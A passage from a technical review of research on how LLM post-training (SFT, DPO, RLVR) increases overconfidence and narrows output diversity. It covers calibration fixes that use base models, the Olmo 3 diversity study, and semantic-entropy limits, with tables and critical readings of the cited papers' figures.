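| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

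High-confidence errors rose between 10-fold and 35-fold, partly because post-trained models gave more answers with confidence above 0.95, including correct ones. The third column, calculated from the paper's counts, adjusts for this. If confidence were accurate, no more than about 5% of the answers above 0.95 would be wrong. All five base models met this standard, and none of the post-trained models did. Two annotators checked 500 of the post-trained models' errors by hand and confirmed 493 of them, so faulty grading can't explain the result.

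The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, because the paper's tables conflict. A breakdown by dataset gives Qwen3-8B 92 high-confidence errors before post-training and 924 after, a tenfold increase instead of a 35-fold one. The main table shows accuracy falling by 8 to 11 points in every pair, while the breakdown shows it rising by 9 to 15 points in the pairs it covers. The conflict over accuracy also affects the ECE result, because the fall in the main table could by itself account for about 40% of the increase in ECE for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

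### Whether the prompts matched

In the main comparison, the two models in each pair were given different prompts. The base models received an instruction to reply with only a name, followed by two worked examples. The post-trained models received the instruction in their chat format, without the examples. To separate the effect of the format from that of training, Huang and colleagues also gave three post-trained models a bare prompt containing only "Q:", the question and "A:".

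| Model | Base, instruction and examples | Post-trained, bare prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the increase, but their counts support this only for Mistral-7B, and only narrowly. LLaMA-3-8B made 619 more high-confidence errors than its base model in the chat format and 90 more with the bare prompt, so about 85% of the increase depended on the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, the share was about 66%. The paper describes the bare prompt as identical to the base models' prompt, but it lacked the instruction and worked examples given to the base models, and such examples can improve calibration.

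Training still seems to have a substantial effect, since even with the bare prompt, the post-trained models made 4 to 14 times as many high-confidence errors as the base models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the same plain prompt for base and post-trained models, and most of the increase in ECE remained. The two results are compatible, because a modest rise in confidence can push many answers over a fixed threshold while changing ECE much less.

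### Which training stage does the damage

Huang and colleagues also separated the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning by testing every stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented post-trained version of LLaMA-3.1-8B. Answers averaged about three tokens at each stage, so their length can't explain the differences between stages. Entropy in the table measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible first tokens of its answer.

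| Stage | High-confidence errors | Share of answers above 0.95 that were wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4.1% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 258 | 8.0% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 852 | 13.5% | 1.94 |

In the Zephyr models, built on Mistral-7B, whether SFT reduced confident errors depends on the confidence threshold. At 0.95, errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. But the SFT model answered in sentences, and the less predictable filler words lowered its average token probability. At 0.80, it made slightly more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA and found the same order of stages as in Tülu 3, with an ECE of 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RLVR.

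SFT therefore did some damage in these models, and later stages added to it. Huang and colleagues blame the SFT loss, which rewards the model for putting all its probability on the one token in the example. That can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining uses the same loss. The problems with SFT data described earlier are a more plausible cause, but neither paper tests this.

The DPO loss given earlier can be written as $-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is how far training has raised the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. Its slope is

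$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\Delta}\bigl[-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)\bigr] = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

which is negative for every $\Delta$. Conflicting labels can still balance at a finite $\Delta$, as in the earlier example of raters who split 60 to 40. If a pair appears with only one label, however, a larger $\Delta$ always lowers the loss, so training has no natural stopping point. This shows that the gap between two responses tends to grow. It doesn't prove that confidence on unrelated factual questions must grow with it.

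As a test, Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on $\beta\Delta$, set lower where the reference model was less certain, and trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for up to ten passes over the same data. The model began with 1,615 high-confidence errors. After eight passes, it had 2,409 with standard DPO and 1,559 with the ceiling. The ceiling prevented the increase but barely reduced the original number, and after a single pass it made only a 2.4% difference.

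### What happens when a user asks how sure the model is

These counts use token probabilities, but post-training also distorts the confidence that a model reports when a user asks for it.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have written it. They showed six post-trained models MMLU questions with a proposed answer, either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They then asked how likely the answer was to be right, and repeated this with each of the four options as the proposed answer. Average confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn, whichever way they measured it.

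| How the experimenters read confidence | Extra confidence in the model's "own" answer | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token for "true" | 16 points | 0.10 |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 0.26 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved similarly, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have produced the opposite result. The prompt for percentages also changed "your answer" to "the answer", so the position of the answer may not explain the whole difference. Developers can use this effect without retraining or a base model by pasting the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. This helps, but the percentages are still not consistent. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but averaged between 135% and 243% when the answers came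 from the user, depending on the method, and between 198% and 315% when they came from the assistant.

The own-answer effect doesn't explain why models state high confidence to begin with. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) trace this to the reward models used in RLHF, which gave higher scores to responses that expressed high confidence, regardless of quality. A language model trained on such scores can increase its reward by always expressing high confidence.

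To test this, they changed the reward in two ways. One version added confidence scores to the reward model's training data so that the model could learn how confidence relates to quality. The other adjusted each reward based on its difference from a running average of past rewards. Both reduced calibration error while performing about as well as ordinary RLHF, which supports the idea that the reward was a cause. The finding applies most directly to stated confidence, and to training that uses a separate reward model, which DPO doesn't have.

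### Asking the question again

Another option is to check whether repeated samples agree, rather than rely on the model's self-assessment. This works badly on the errors that Huang and colleagues counted. At a temperature of 0.7, 68% of the high-confidence errors from Mistral-7B's post-trained version persisted on resampling, as did 72% of those from Qwen3-8B. Among answers above 0.95 confidence, agreement between ten samples separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. This test is harder than the one in which Müller and colleagues found agreement useful, because it excludes the answers where the model showed uncertainty.

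Rewording the question gives more information about whether an answer is correct. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They sampled 12 answers per question, either all from one wording or two from each of six paraphrases, and measured uncertainty by how widely the answers varied in meaning. The table shows how well low uncertainty predicted a correct answer, again measured by AUROC.

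| Model | TriviaQA, one wording | TriviaQA, six wordings | Natural Questions, one wording | Natural Questions, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Llama 2 chat | 0.792 | 0.836 | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Paraphrasing closed about half the gap between the two models, but barely helped the base model, whose answers to a single wording were already about as informative as its answers to several. Cox and colleagues suggest that post-training made the chat model overfit to particular wordings. The direct evidence for this is weaker, because both models were sensitive to wording and the chat model only slightly more so. With two wordings of each TriviaQA question, differences between wordings accounted for 38% of the chat model's variation and 34% of the base model's, compared with about 17% for a model unaffected by wording. Cox and colleagues also use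 "calibration" to mean AUROC, so their figures don't show whether confidence matches accuracy.

### Scoring the answer with the base model

If the base model has the better confidence, a developer can let the post-trained model write the answer and take the confidence from its base. Tan and colleagues do this in two ways. The simpler one, BaseCal-ReEval, works as follows:

1. The post-trained model answers the question as usual.
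2. The software feeds the same prompt and answer to the base model, which doesn't generate anything.
3. At each position, the software reads the probability that the base model gives to the token the post-trained model chose.
4. The average of these probabilities becomes the confidence.

For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, this is

$$c(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

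If the post-trained model gives the two tokens of a name probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99, its own confidence is about 0.99. If the base model gives them 0.45 and 0.95, the user sees the same name with a confidence of 0.70.

But the developer must keep a second model in memory and run it on every answer. BaseCal-Proj avoids most of this extra memory and computation. A language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its final hidden state, which an output layer converts into a probability for each possible next token. Tan and colleagues run both models on the same questions and answers, usually for 10,000 questions, and collect the two hidden states at every token. They then fit a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ so that $Wh_{\text{post}} + b$ is as close as possible to $h_{\text{base}}$ in squared distance, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

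At inference time, the software applies $W$ and $b$ to the post-trained model's hidden states and passes the result through the base model's output layer. The rest of the base model is no longer needed. The post-trained model still generates its text from the original hidden states, so the answers stay the same.

The team tested both methods on post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B. The table gives the average ECE over the three models. The last column is for temperature scaling, which sets the temperature to minimize log loss on questions with known answers.

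| Dataset | Model's own probabilities | BaseCal-ReEval | BaseCal-Proj | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.264 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.078 |
| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.082 |
| MMLU | 0.204 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.143 |

ReEval cut the average ECE by 56%, and Proj cut it by 50%. The remaining error was low on TriviaQA and MMLU but substantial on the other datasets, where temperature scaling with labels did much better.

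Part of the remaining error may arise because BaseCal averages token probabilities and applies the base model to answers that another model chose. Suppose the base model spreads its probability over several people's names, but the start of each name makes the rest easy to predict. Token probabilities of 0.2, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.98 average 0.79, although the base model gives the whole name a probability of only 0.19. The evidence that base models are calibrated concerns the total probability of all answers with the same meaning, which can be far from the token average. Base models are also calibrated on their own most probable answers, which may differ from the ones BaseCal scores.

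BaseCal-Proj transferred well between datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, a projection fitted on one question-answering dataset had almost the same ECE on the other datasets as projections fitted on those datasets. A temperature fitted with labels had an ECE 0.089 higher on average when moved to another dataset, because the right correction depends on the model's accuracy, which changes with the questions. Larger models also had lower ECE. With ReEval, the ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.112 for Qwen2.5 7B to 0.044 for the 72B version.

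The linear map's strong performance suggests that post-training leaves much of the information about uncertainty inside the model. Huang and colleagues found independent evidence for this by training simple classifiers on hidden states to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones. Near the last layer, the AUROC was 0.81 for the Mistral-7B base model and 0.80 after ten passes of DPO.

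### Fitting a temperature without correct answers

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model in a more limited way, to choose a temperature for the post-trained model's probabilities. Ordinary temperature scaling requires labels, which are expensive in fields such as medicine. An obvious alternative is to choose the temperature $\tau$ that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's on unlabelled questions:

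$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau>0}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{post}}^{(\tau)}(x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Luo and colleagues found that this makes the post-trained model underconfident, and they traced the problem to questions where the two models choose different answers.

On a question with two options, the post-trained model might give A 95% while the base model gives A 40% and B 60%. Changing the temperature can't reorder the options, so it can lower A towards 50% but not below. The closest match to the base model's 40% is therefore 50%, which requires an infinite temperature. With four options, the optimal temperature can be finite if the base model prefers the post-trained model's close second choice, although Luo and colleagues state their result without this exception. The same temperature applies to every question, so these disagreements lower confidence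 on all the other questions too.

Matching the base model's confidence would be wrong on these questions even if it were possible. That confidence describes the accuracy of the base model's own answer, and post-training often improves the answer. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of questions, and on those the base model is right 30% of the time and the post-trained model 70%. The post-trained model's overall accuracy is 8 percentage points higher (0.2 × 40). If it copied the confidence of a perfectly calibrated base model, it would be underconfident by 8 points on average.

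The method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), therefore fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same option, then applies it to all questions. This removes the main problem but is not exact. Agreement between the models is some evidence that the answer is right, so the base model's confidence on the questions used for fitting is probably a little too low. The method also assumes that the same temperature will suit questions where the models disagree.

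In practice it works about as well as using labels. Luo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of the post-trained Gemma 3 12B on MMLU from 0.237 to 0.086, while temperature scaling with labels reduced it to 0.098. They fitted a separate temperature for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, so the labelled method had little data for each one, which may be why it did slightly worse.

The base model can come from a different model family than the post-trained model. Luo and colleagues used the Gemma 3 12B base model to reduce the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 0.212 to 0.070 on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The approach can therefore be used on some closed models whose base versions haven't been released, as is the case with GPT-4o, provided the company reveals token probabilities.

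On MMLU, BaseCal-Proj and DACA had nearly the same average ECE (0.058), and ReEval did better (0.041). For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECEs of DACA and ReEval were only 0.01 apart, but their Brier scores were 0.180 and 0.147. A shared temperature rescales the model's existing confidence, whereas the base model can give different scores to two answers that the post-trained model was equally sure of.

DACA is also harder to use outside multiple-choice questions. Luo and colleagues report that it extends to open-ended questions, but Tan and colleagues argue that two models rarely produce identical tokens when answering them. Tan and colleagues compare the methods only on MMLU.

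### The answers stay as narrow as before

All these repairs change the confidence attached to an answer, but not the answer itself. In the earlier survey example, the true frequencies of the three replies are 60, 30 and 10%, but the post-trained model gives them 90, 8 and 2% of the time. With a perfect correction from the base model, the software would attach a confidence of 60% to the first reply. The model would still give that reply 90% of the time, so a survey simulated with it would have the wrong distribution. A developer can use the corrected confidence to decide when to withhold an answer or look up documents, but not to restore the other replies to their true frequencies.

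Raising the sampling temperature increases variety, but it rarely uncovers the right answer to a factual question. When Huang and colleagues resampled the post-trained Mistral-7B at temperature 1 on questions it had answered wrong with high confidence, they obtained the correct answer only 12% of the time. For the errors on PopQA, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 42 among the model's possible next tokens. The hidden states may indicate that an answer is wrong, but that isn't enough to identify the right one.

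The correction methods also depend on access to a base model. BaseCal-ReEval needs the full base model for every answer. BaseCal-Proj needs the full base model during fitting, and afterwards needs the base model's output layer and the post-trained model's hidden states, which commercial APIs generally don't provide. A developer using Qwen 3 32B, whose base version is unreleased, could try DACA with another company's base model, but couldn't use BaseCal in its tested form.

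Tan and colleagues tested BaseCal mainly on short factual answers and left long answers and complex reasoning for later work. Extending it to reasoning may be difficult because base models are underconfident when they use a chain of thought, so the developer would be using one miscalibrated model to correct another.

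## Where diversity is lost: three ways of training Olmo 3 from one base

Correcting a post-trained model's confidence doesn't restore the answers it has stopped giving. To restore them, a developer needs to know which training stage removed them, because that determines how much training to redo. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity after each post-training stage of Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint for every stage.

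### Three lineages

The study covers the base model and 12 models trained from it, all with 7 billion weights. Ettinger and colleagues divide the post-trained models into three lineages, which differ in training stages and data.

| Lineage | Training | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Think (3 models) | SFT, DPO and RLVR, starting from the base | For SFT, 2.3 million answers with reasoning, written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 |
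| Instruct (3 models) | SFT, DPO and RLVR, starting from the Think SFT checkpoint | For SFT, 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from several sources including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 |
| RL-Zero (6 models) | Reinforcement learning only, starting from the base | Mathematics, code, instruction following or general prompts, depending on the model |

None of the reinforcement learning stages penalised the model for moving away from a reference model.

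Karouzos and colleagues tested the models on 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. The team deleted the Think models' reasoning before measuring, so the results describe only the variety in the final answers.

### Measuring differences in meaning

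The main measure uses embeddings. A separate neural network converts each answer into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For $K$ answers with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_K$, semantic diversity is the average distance between pairs:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

It is 0 if all the answers have the same embedding and 1 if they are unrelated. The team also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many different answers the 16 samples effectively contain. The score is $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities divided by $K$.

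If the 16 samples consist of two unrelated answers, each given eight times, 64 of the 120 pairs differ, so $D$ is 0.53, and the Vendi score is 2. If one answer appears 15 times and the other once, $D$ falls to 0.125 and the Vendi score to about 1.26. Real answers to the same prompt share a topic, so the distance between even quite different answers is well below 1. Averaged over the 15 tasks, $D$ was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

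Some other measures rose or barely changed. On WritingPrompts, which asks for stories, $D$ fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in Think, while a measure of the variety of word sequences in the stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Think's stories used more varied language but were more alike in content. On PRISM, which asks about contested values, Think lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity, but a score for how far the answers contradicted one another only fell from 1.09 to 1.04, where 1 is neutral. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think still expressed a range of opinions or was merely inconsistent.

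### Losses at each stage

The table gives the average share of the base model's semantic diversity that remained after each stage.

| Lineage | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (no SFT) | (no DPO) | 93% |

Think lost 62% of the base diversity at SFT, and the later stages made little difference. Instruct was 38% below the base after SFT and lost another 23 points at DPO. The two lineages therefore had their largest drops at different stages, despite using the same sequence of methods, and ended at similar levels.

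Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Two teacher models with related training give SFT only a narrow range of answers to reproduce. DPO then has little diversity left to remove, because the preferred and rejected responses are already alike. The Instruct data came from more sources, so more diversity remained until DPO.

This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't vary the number of teachers while keeping everything else fixed. The SFT datasets also differ in whether they contain reasoning and in the kinds of task they cover, and the two lineages start SFT from different checkpoints. Karouzos and colleagues generally write that diversity "co-varies" with the data, but they assume a causal effect when they advise against training on the output of only one or two teachers.

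The averages also hide changes in the opposite direction. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37%.

### Wrong answers removed and right answers lost

Some narrowing is an improvement, because a model that stops making mistakes gives more similar answers even if it still produces every valid one. To separate this effect from the loss of valid answers, Karouzos and colleagues recalculated $D$ using only the correct answers, on six tasks where software can check them. The table shows two of these tasks: IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions about the form of its response, and MBPP, a set of short Python problems.

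| Task | Model | Accuracy | Diversity, all answers | Diversity, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Base | 45% | 0.349 | 0.333 |
| IFEval | Think | 79% | 0.196 | 0.187 |
| IFEval | Instruct | 82% | 0.154 | 0.155 |
| MBPP | Base | 19% | 0.291 | 0.196 |
| MBPP | Think | 44% | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| MBPP | Instruct | 38% | 0.069 | 0.058 |

On IFEval, Think's overall diversity fell by 0.153 and its diversity among correct answers fell by 0.146. About 95% of the loss remains after removing incorrect answers, compared with 91% for Instruct. This makes sense because a response that breaks a formatting rule usually covers the same subject as one that follows it. On MBPP, wrong programs contributed much more of the base model's diversity, and 62 to 65% of the loss remains.

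The paper's text gives different shares, 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. The table implies that 38% of the MBPP loss in Instruct came from removing errors, so the paper may have swapped the two parts. On either set of figures, most of the narrowing on IFEval affected valid responses, but the result for MBPP is less clear. By contrast, at most about a tenth of the loss on HumanEval, another programming test, remains among correct programs.

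The comparison is inexact because each model's figures include only the prompts it answered correctly at least twice, so the base model's figures come from fewer and probably easier problems. The comparison also can't be applied to stories or contested questions, which have no correct answers. For those tasks, nobody knows how much of the base model's variety was useful and how much came from responses that ignored the prompt.

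### Widening a model that has already narrowed

For a developer whose model has low diversity, the most useful comparison is between the SFT checkpoints of Think and Instruct. Instruct-SFT started from Think-SFT, and further training on the broader data raised its diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's. SFT can therefore increase a model's diversity as well as reduce it, without starting again from the base.

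Karouzos and colleagues report that the median task regained 40% of the lost diversity. That task is GSM8K, where the base scored 0.172, Think-SFT 0.061 and Instruct-SFT 0.105:

$$\frac{0.105 - 0.061}{0.172 - 0.061} \approx 0.40$$

But few tasks were near the median. The same calculation for the other 14 tasks gives 53% to 89% on seven and 16% or less on the remaining seven.

| Task | Base | Think-SFT | Instruct-SFT | Share regained | Final Instruct |
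|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.327 | 89% | 0.115 |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 | 0.054 | 0.132 | 85% | 0.057 |
| XSum news summaries | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.282 | 53% | 0.081 |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.061 | 0.105 | 40% | 0.078 |
| PRISM | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 13% | 0.090 |
| WritingPrompts | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 12% | 0.202 |
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.191 | 0.172 | none | 0.154 |

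Stories and answers to questions about values, where users have the most reason to want variety, regained very little diversity. Responses to IFEval and to WildBench, a collection of real user requests, became even less diverse.

Among correct answers alone, Instruct-SFT regained 51% of the lost diversity on GSM8K, 87% on algebra and 92% on geometry. A return of old mistakes is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the regained diversity, although Instruct-SFT was less accurate than Think-SFT in mathematics (73% against 92% on GSM8K). For summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, however, the extra diversity came with much lower quality. GPT-4.1-mini judged Think-SFT's summaries better than human-written references 97% of the time, compared with 20% for Instruct-SFT and 48% for the base model.

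Another possible explanation is the format, because Think-SFT reasons before it answers and Instruct-SFT doesn't. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by giving the Think models an empty reasoning section, which forced them to answer directly, and concluded that suppressing the reasoning doesn't restore diversity. This holds for most tasks in their results, but not for summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), where the final Think model's diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Its win rate against the reference summaries also fell from 38% to 13%. Much of the added diversity may therefore have come from bad summaries.

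If the comparison starts from Think-SFT without reasoning, the median share regained by Instruct-SFT drops from 40% to about 16%. The figures for mathematics hardly change, at 42% on GSM8K and over 80% on algebra and geometry. The broader data therefore seem to have had a real effect on mathematics, but the evidence for an effect on the average task is much weaker.

Whatever caused the gain, it didn't last. DPO reduced Instruct's diversity from 62% to 39% of the base level, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 34%, slightly below Think-SFT's level. A developer who uses SFT to increase a model's diversity would probably have to skip or change the usual preference tuning to keep the gain.

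The 62% that Instruct-SFT reached from a narrowed checkpoint shows that some repair is possible. But the study did not train a model on the Instruct data directly from the base, so it does not show whether doing so would preserve more, or how much more.

### How much RL-Zero learned

RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but this may be because, by most measures, training barely changed the model. The 93% figure alone is therefore not a good reason for a developer to apply reinforcement learning directly to the base.

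| Model | GSM8K, one attempt | GSM8K, vote of 16 | IFEval | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56% | 80% | 45% | 2% |
| RL-Zero, range of six models | 50–61% | 75–84% | 46–60% | 1–67% |
| Instruct | 80% | 88% | 82% | 81% |
| Think | 93% | 93% | 79% | 88% |

On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models ranged from slightly worse than the base to slightly better. The judge had no clear preference between their stories and the base model's, although it preferred Think's and Instruct's stories about 97% of the time. A developer who needs Think's accuracy can't get it from these RL-Zero models, no matter how varied their answers are.

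Two of the RL-Zero models did learn something substantial, so they are a better test of whether reinforcement learning preserves diversity. The one trained on instruction following raised its IFEval score from 45% to 60%, though it remained about 20 points behind Think and Instruct. Its diversity on that task also rose, from 0.349 to 0.397 across all responses and from 0.333 to 0.371 among correct ones.

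The other was the longer-trained coding model, whose HumanEval score rose from 2% to 67%. Its diversity over all programs was slightly above the base model's, but its correct programs were less varied, with $D$ falling from 0.123 to 0.071. Instruct's correct programs scored 0.091. On a separate measure, which compares the structure of programs, there was almost no change (0.576 against 0.590 for the base). The base model is also a poor reference point here, because the paper's tables give its HumanEval accuracy as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another. Some of the apparent learning may just be writing programs in a form that the grading software accepts.

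Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the penalty for moving away from the reference model could help preserve diversity. Their results only weakly support this, because Instruct's reinforcement learning had no such penalty either and still narrowed the model. They also suggest that more specific rewards cause more narrowing, and that code rewards cause the most. But the type of reward can't be the only influence, because on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the first coding model scored 0.178 and the longer-trained one scored 0.314, almost the same as the base model's 0.319.

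Results on algebra give better evidence that the diversity RL-Zero kept is useful. Its mathematics model and the Think model with reasoning suppressed were both about 49% accurate, but RL-Zero's correct solutions were twice as varied. A majority vote among 16 answers raised RL-Zero's accuracy by 15 points and Think's by 7. When models are equally accurate, the more varied ones benefit more from repeated sampling. On GSM8K, however, a single answer from Think was right 93% of the time, while a majority vote among 16 answers from the base model was right only 80% of the time.

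### The effect of a shared temperature

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although 1.0 is recommended for the base. At its recommended settings, the base had an average diversity of 0.368 instead of 0.323. They conclude that temperature can't explain a loss as large as Think's.

That check covers only the base model, and a low temperature can reduce diversity proportionally more in a model whose probabilities are already concentrated. In the earlier survey example, at temperature 1, two samples from the 90/8/2 model differ about a third as often as two from the 60/30/10 model. At 0.6, they differ less than a tenth as often, with a 4% chance for the 90/8/2 model and 41% for the 60/30/10 model.

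Language models generate many tokens per answer, so the effect on Olmo 3 could be larger or smaller. The final models therefore retained 34% and 38% only at this temperature, and the figures cover one family of models at one size.

### What narrowing does to uncertainty estimates

Repeated sampling can reveal uncertainty only if a model gives different answers when it is unsure. One common estimate, semantic entropy, groups the samples by meaning and calculates

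$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in cluster $c$. If ten samples all fall into one cluster, $H$ is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Among such questions, semantic entropy can't separate correct answers from errors at all, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) tested how often this happens before and after post-training by comparing the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B. The test used 200 questions from TruthfulQA, with ten samples per question at temperature 1 and at most 40 tokens per answer.

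| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Average clusters per question | 9.26 | 3.58 |
| Questions with a single cluster | 1.0% | 28.5% |
| Average semantic entropy | 2.158 | 0.832 |

The clusters don't directly measure meaning, however. Liu joined two answers if they shared at least 40% of the distinct pairs of adjacent characters found in either. A model asked what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds might reply "Nothing happens" or "They pass through you". These mean much the same thing but share about 3% of their character pairs, so the method would separate them. "It is safe" and "It is not safe" share 75% and would end up in the same cluster.

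Rewording clearly increased the counts. Of all 790 questions, 322 had several character clusters but only one cluster when Liu used embeddings. The share of questions with a single cluster was 40% with character clustering and 79% with embeddings. On 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens also increased the instruct model's average from 3.02 clusters to 8.30, probably because longer answers have more room for differences in wording.

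Embedding clusters are not a reliable count of distinct meanings, because the count depends on the similarity threshold. In a test on another model, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the share of questions with a single cluster from 94% to 14%. More importantly, Liu never regrouped the base model's answers by meaning, so some of its 9.26 clusters may be different wordings of the same answer. The comparison is good evidence that post-training made Qwen's short answers more uniform, but it doesn't show that the base model gave 2.6 times as many distinct answers.

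The base model's high count would also be a problem for uncertainty estimation. The highest possible entropy with ten samples is $\ln 10$, or about 2.303, and the base model averaged 2.158. A score that is close to its maximum on almost every question is no more useful for identifying the doubtful ones than a score that is always zero. Liu didn't test how well the base model's entropy predicted errors. Cox and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 using differences in meaning, and their results are better evidence that post-training weakens sampling-based estimates.

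Liu measured how well two kinds of entropy detect the instruct model's errors. Over all 790 questions, semantic entropy from character clusters had an AUROC of 0.548. The average entropy of the token probabilities, which requires only one answer, had an AUROC of 0.599. It still reached 0.603 on the questions where all the sampled answers fell into one cluster, so the token probabilities contained some information that the samples did not. But this signal is too weak for a developer to rely on alone.

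Agreement among samples can also be misleading. In the Olmo 3 study, taking a majority vote lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA for every model, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute the drop to samples converging on common misconceptions. Even the more diverse base model lost accuracy, so greater diversity doesn't prevent the problem.

Raising the temperature helped Qwen only a little. In a test with five samples on each of 50 questions, the share of questions with a single cluster fell from 62% at temperature 0.3 to 42% at 1.0 and 38% at 1.5. Other post-trained models were much less uniform to begin with. Using the same character clusters, Mistral-7B-Instruct averaged 7.87 clusters and the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 averaged 7.27.

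Liu also tested the training stages of Zephyr and Tülu 3, and concluded that DPO, not SFT, causes the collapse. In Zephyr, the share of questions with a single cluster supports this, rising from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4% after DPO. But Zephyr's average number of clusters fell by almost the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01. In Tülu 3, the average fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after SFT and recovered to 9.31 after DPO and RLVR. As in Olmo 3, the stage at which diversity falls and whether it recovers depend on the training recipe.

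## How the reinforcement learning objective concentrates probability

Reinforcement learning narrowed Olmo 3 Instruct a little further after DPO, but that result comes from one family of models and may not hold for other developers' models. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make a more general prediction from the training objective by working out what a model would look like if training succeeded perfectly. They find that under common settings, even this ideal model would put nearly all its probability on a few of the good answers, an outcome known as mode collapse.

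### The distribution with the highest score

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Since $R(y) = \beta \ln e^{R(y)/\beta}$, both terms fit into one sum:

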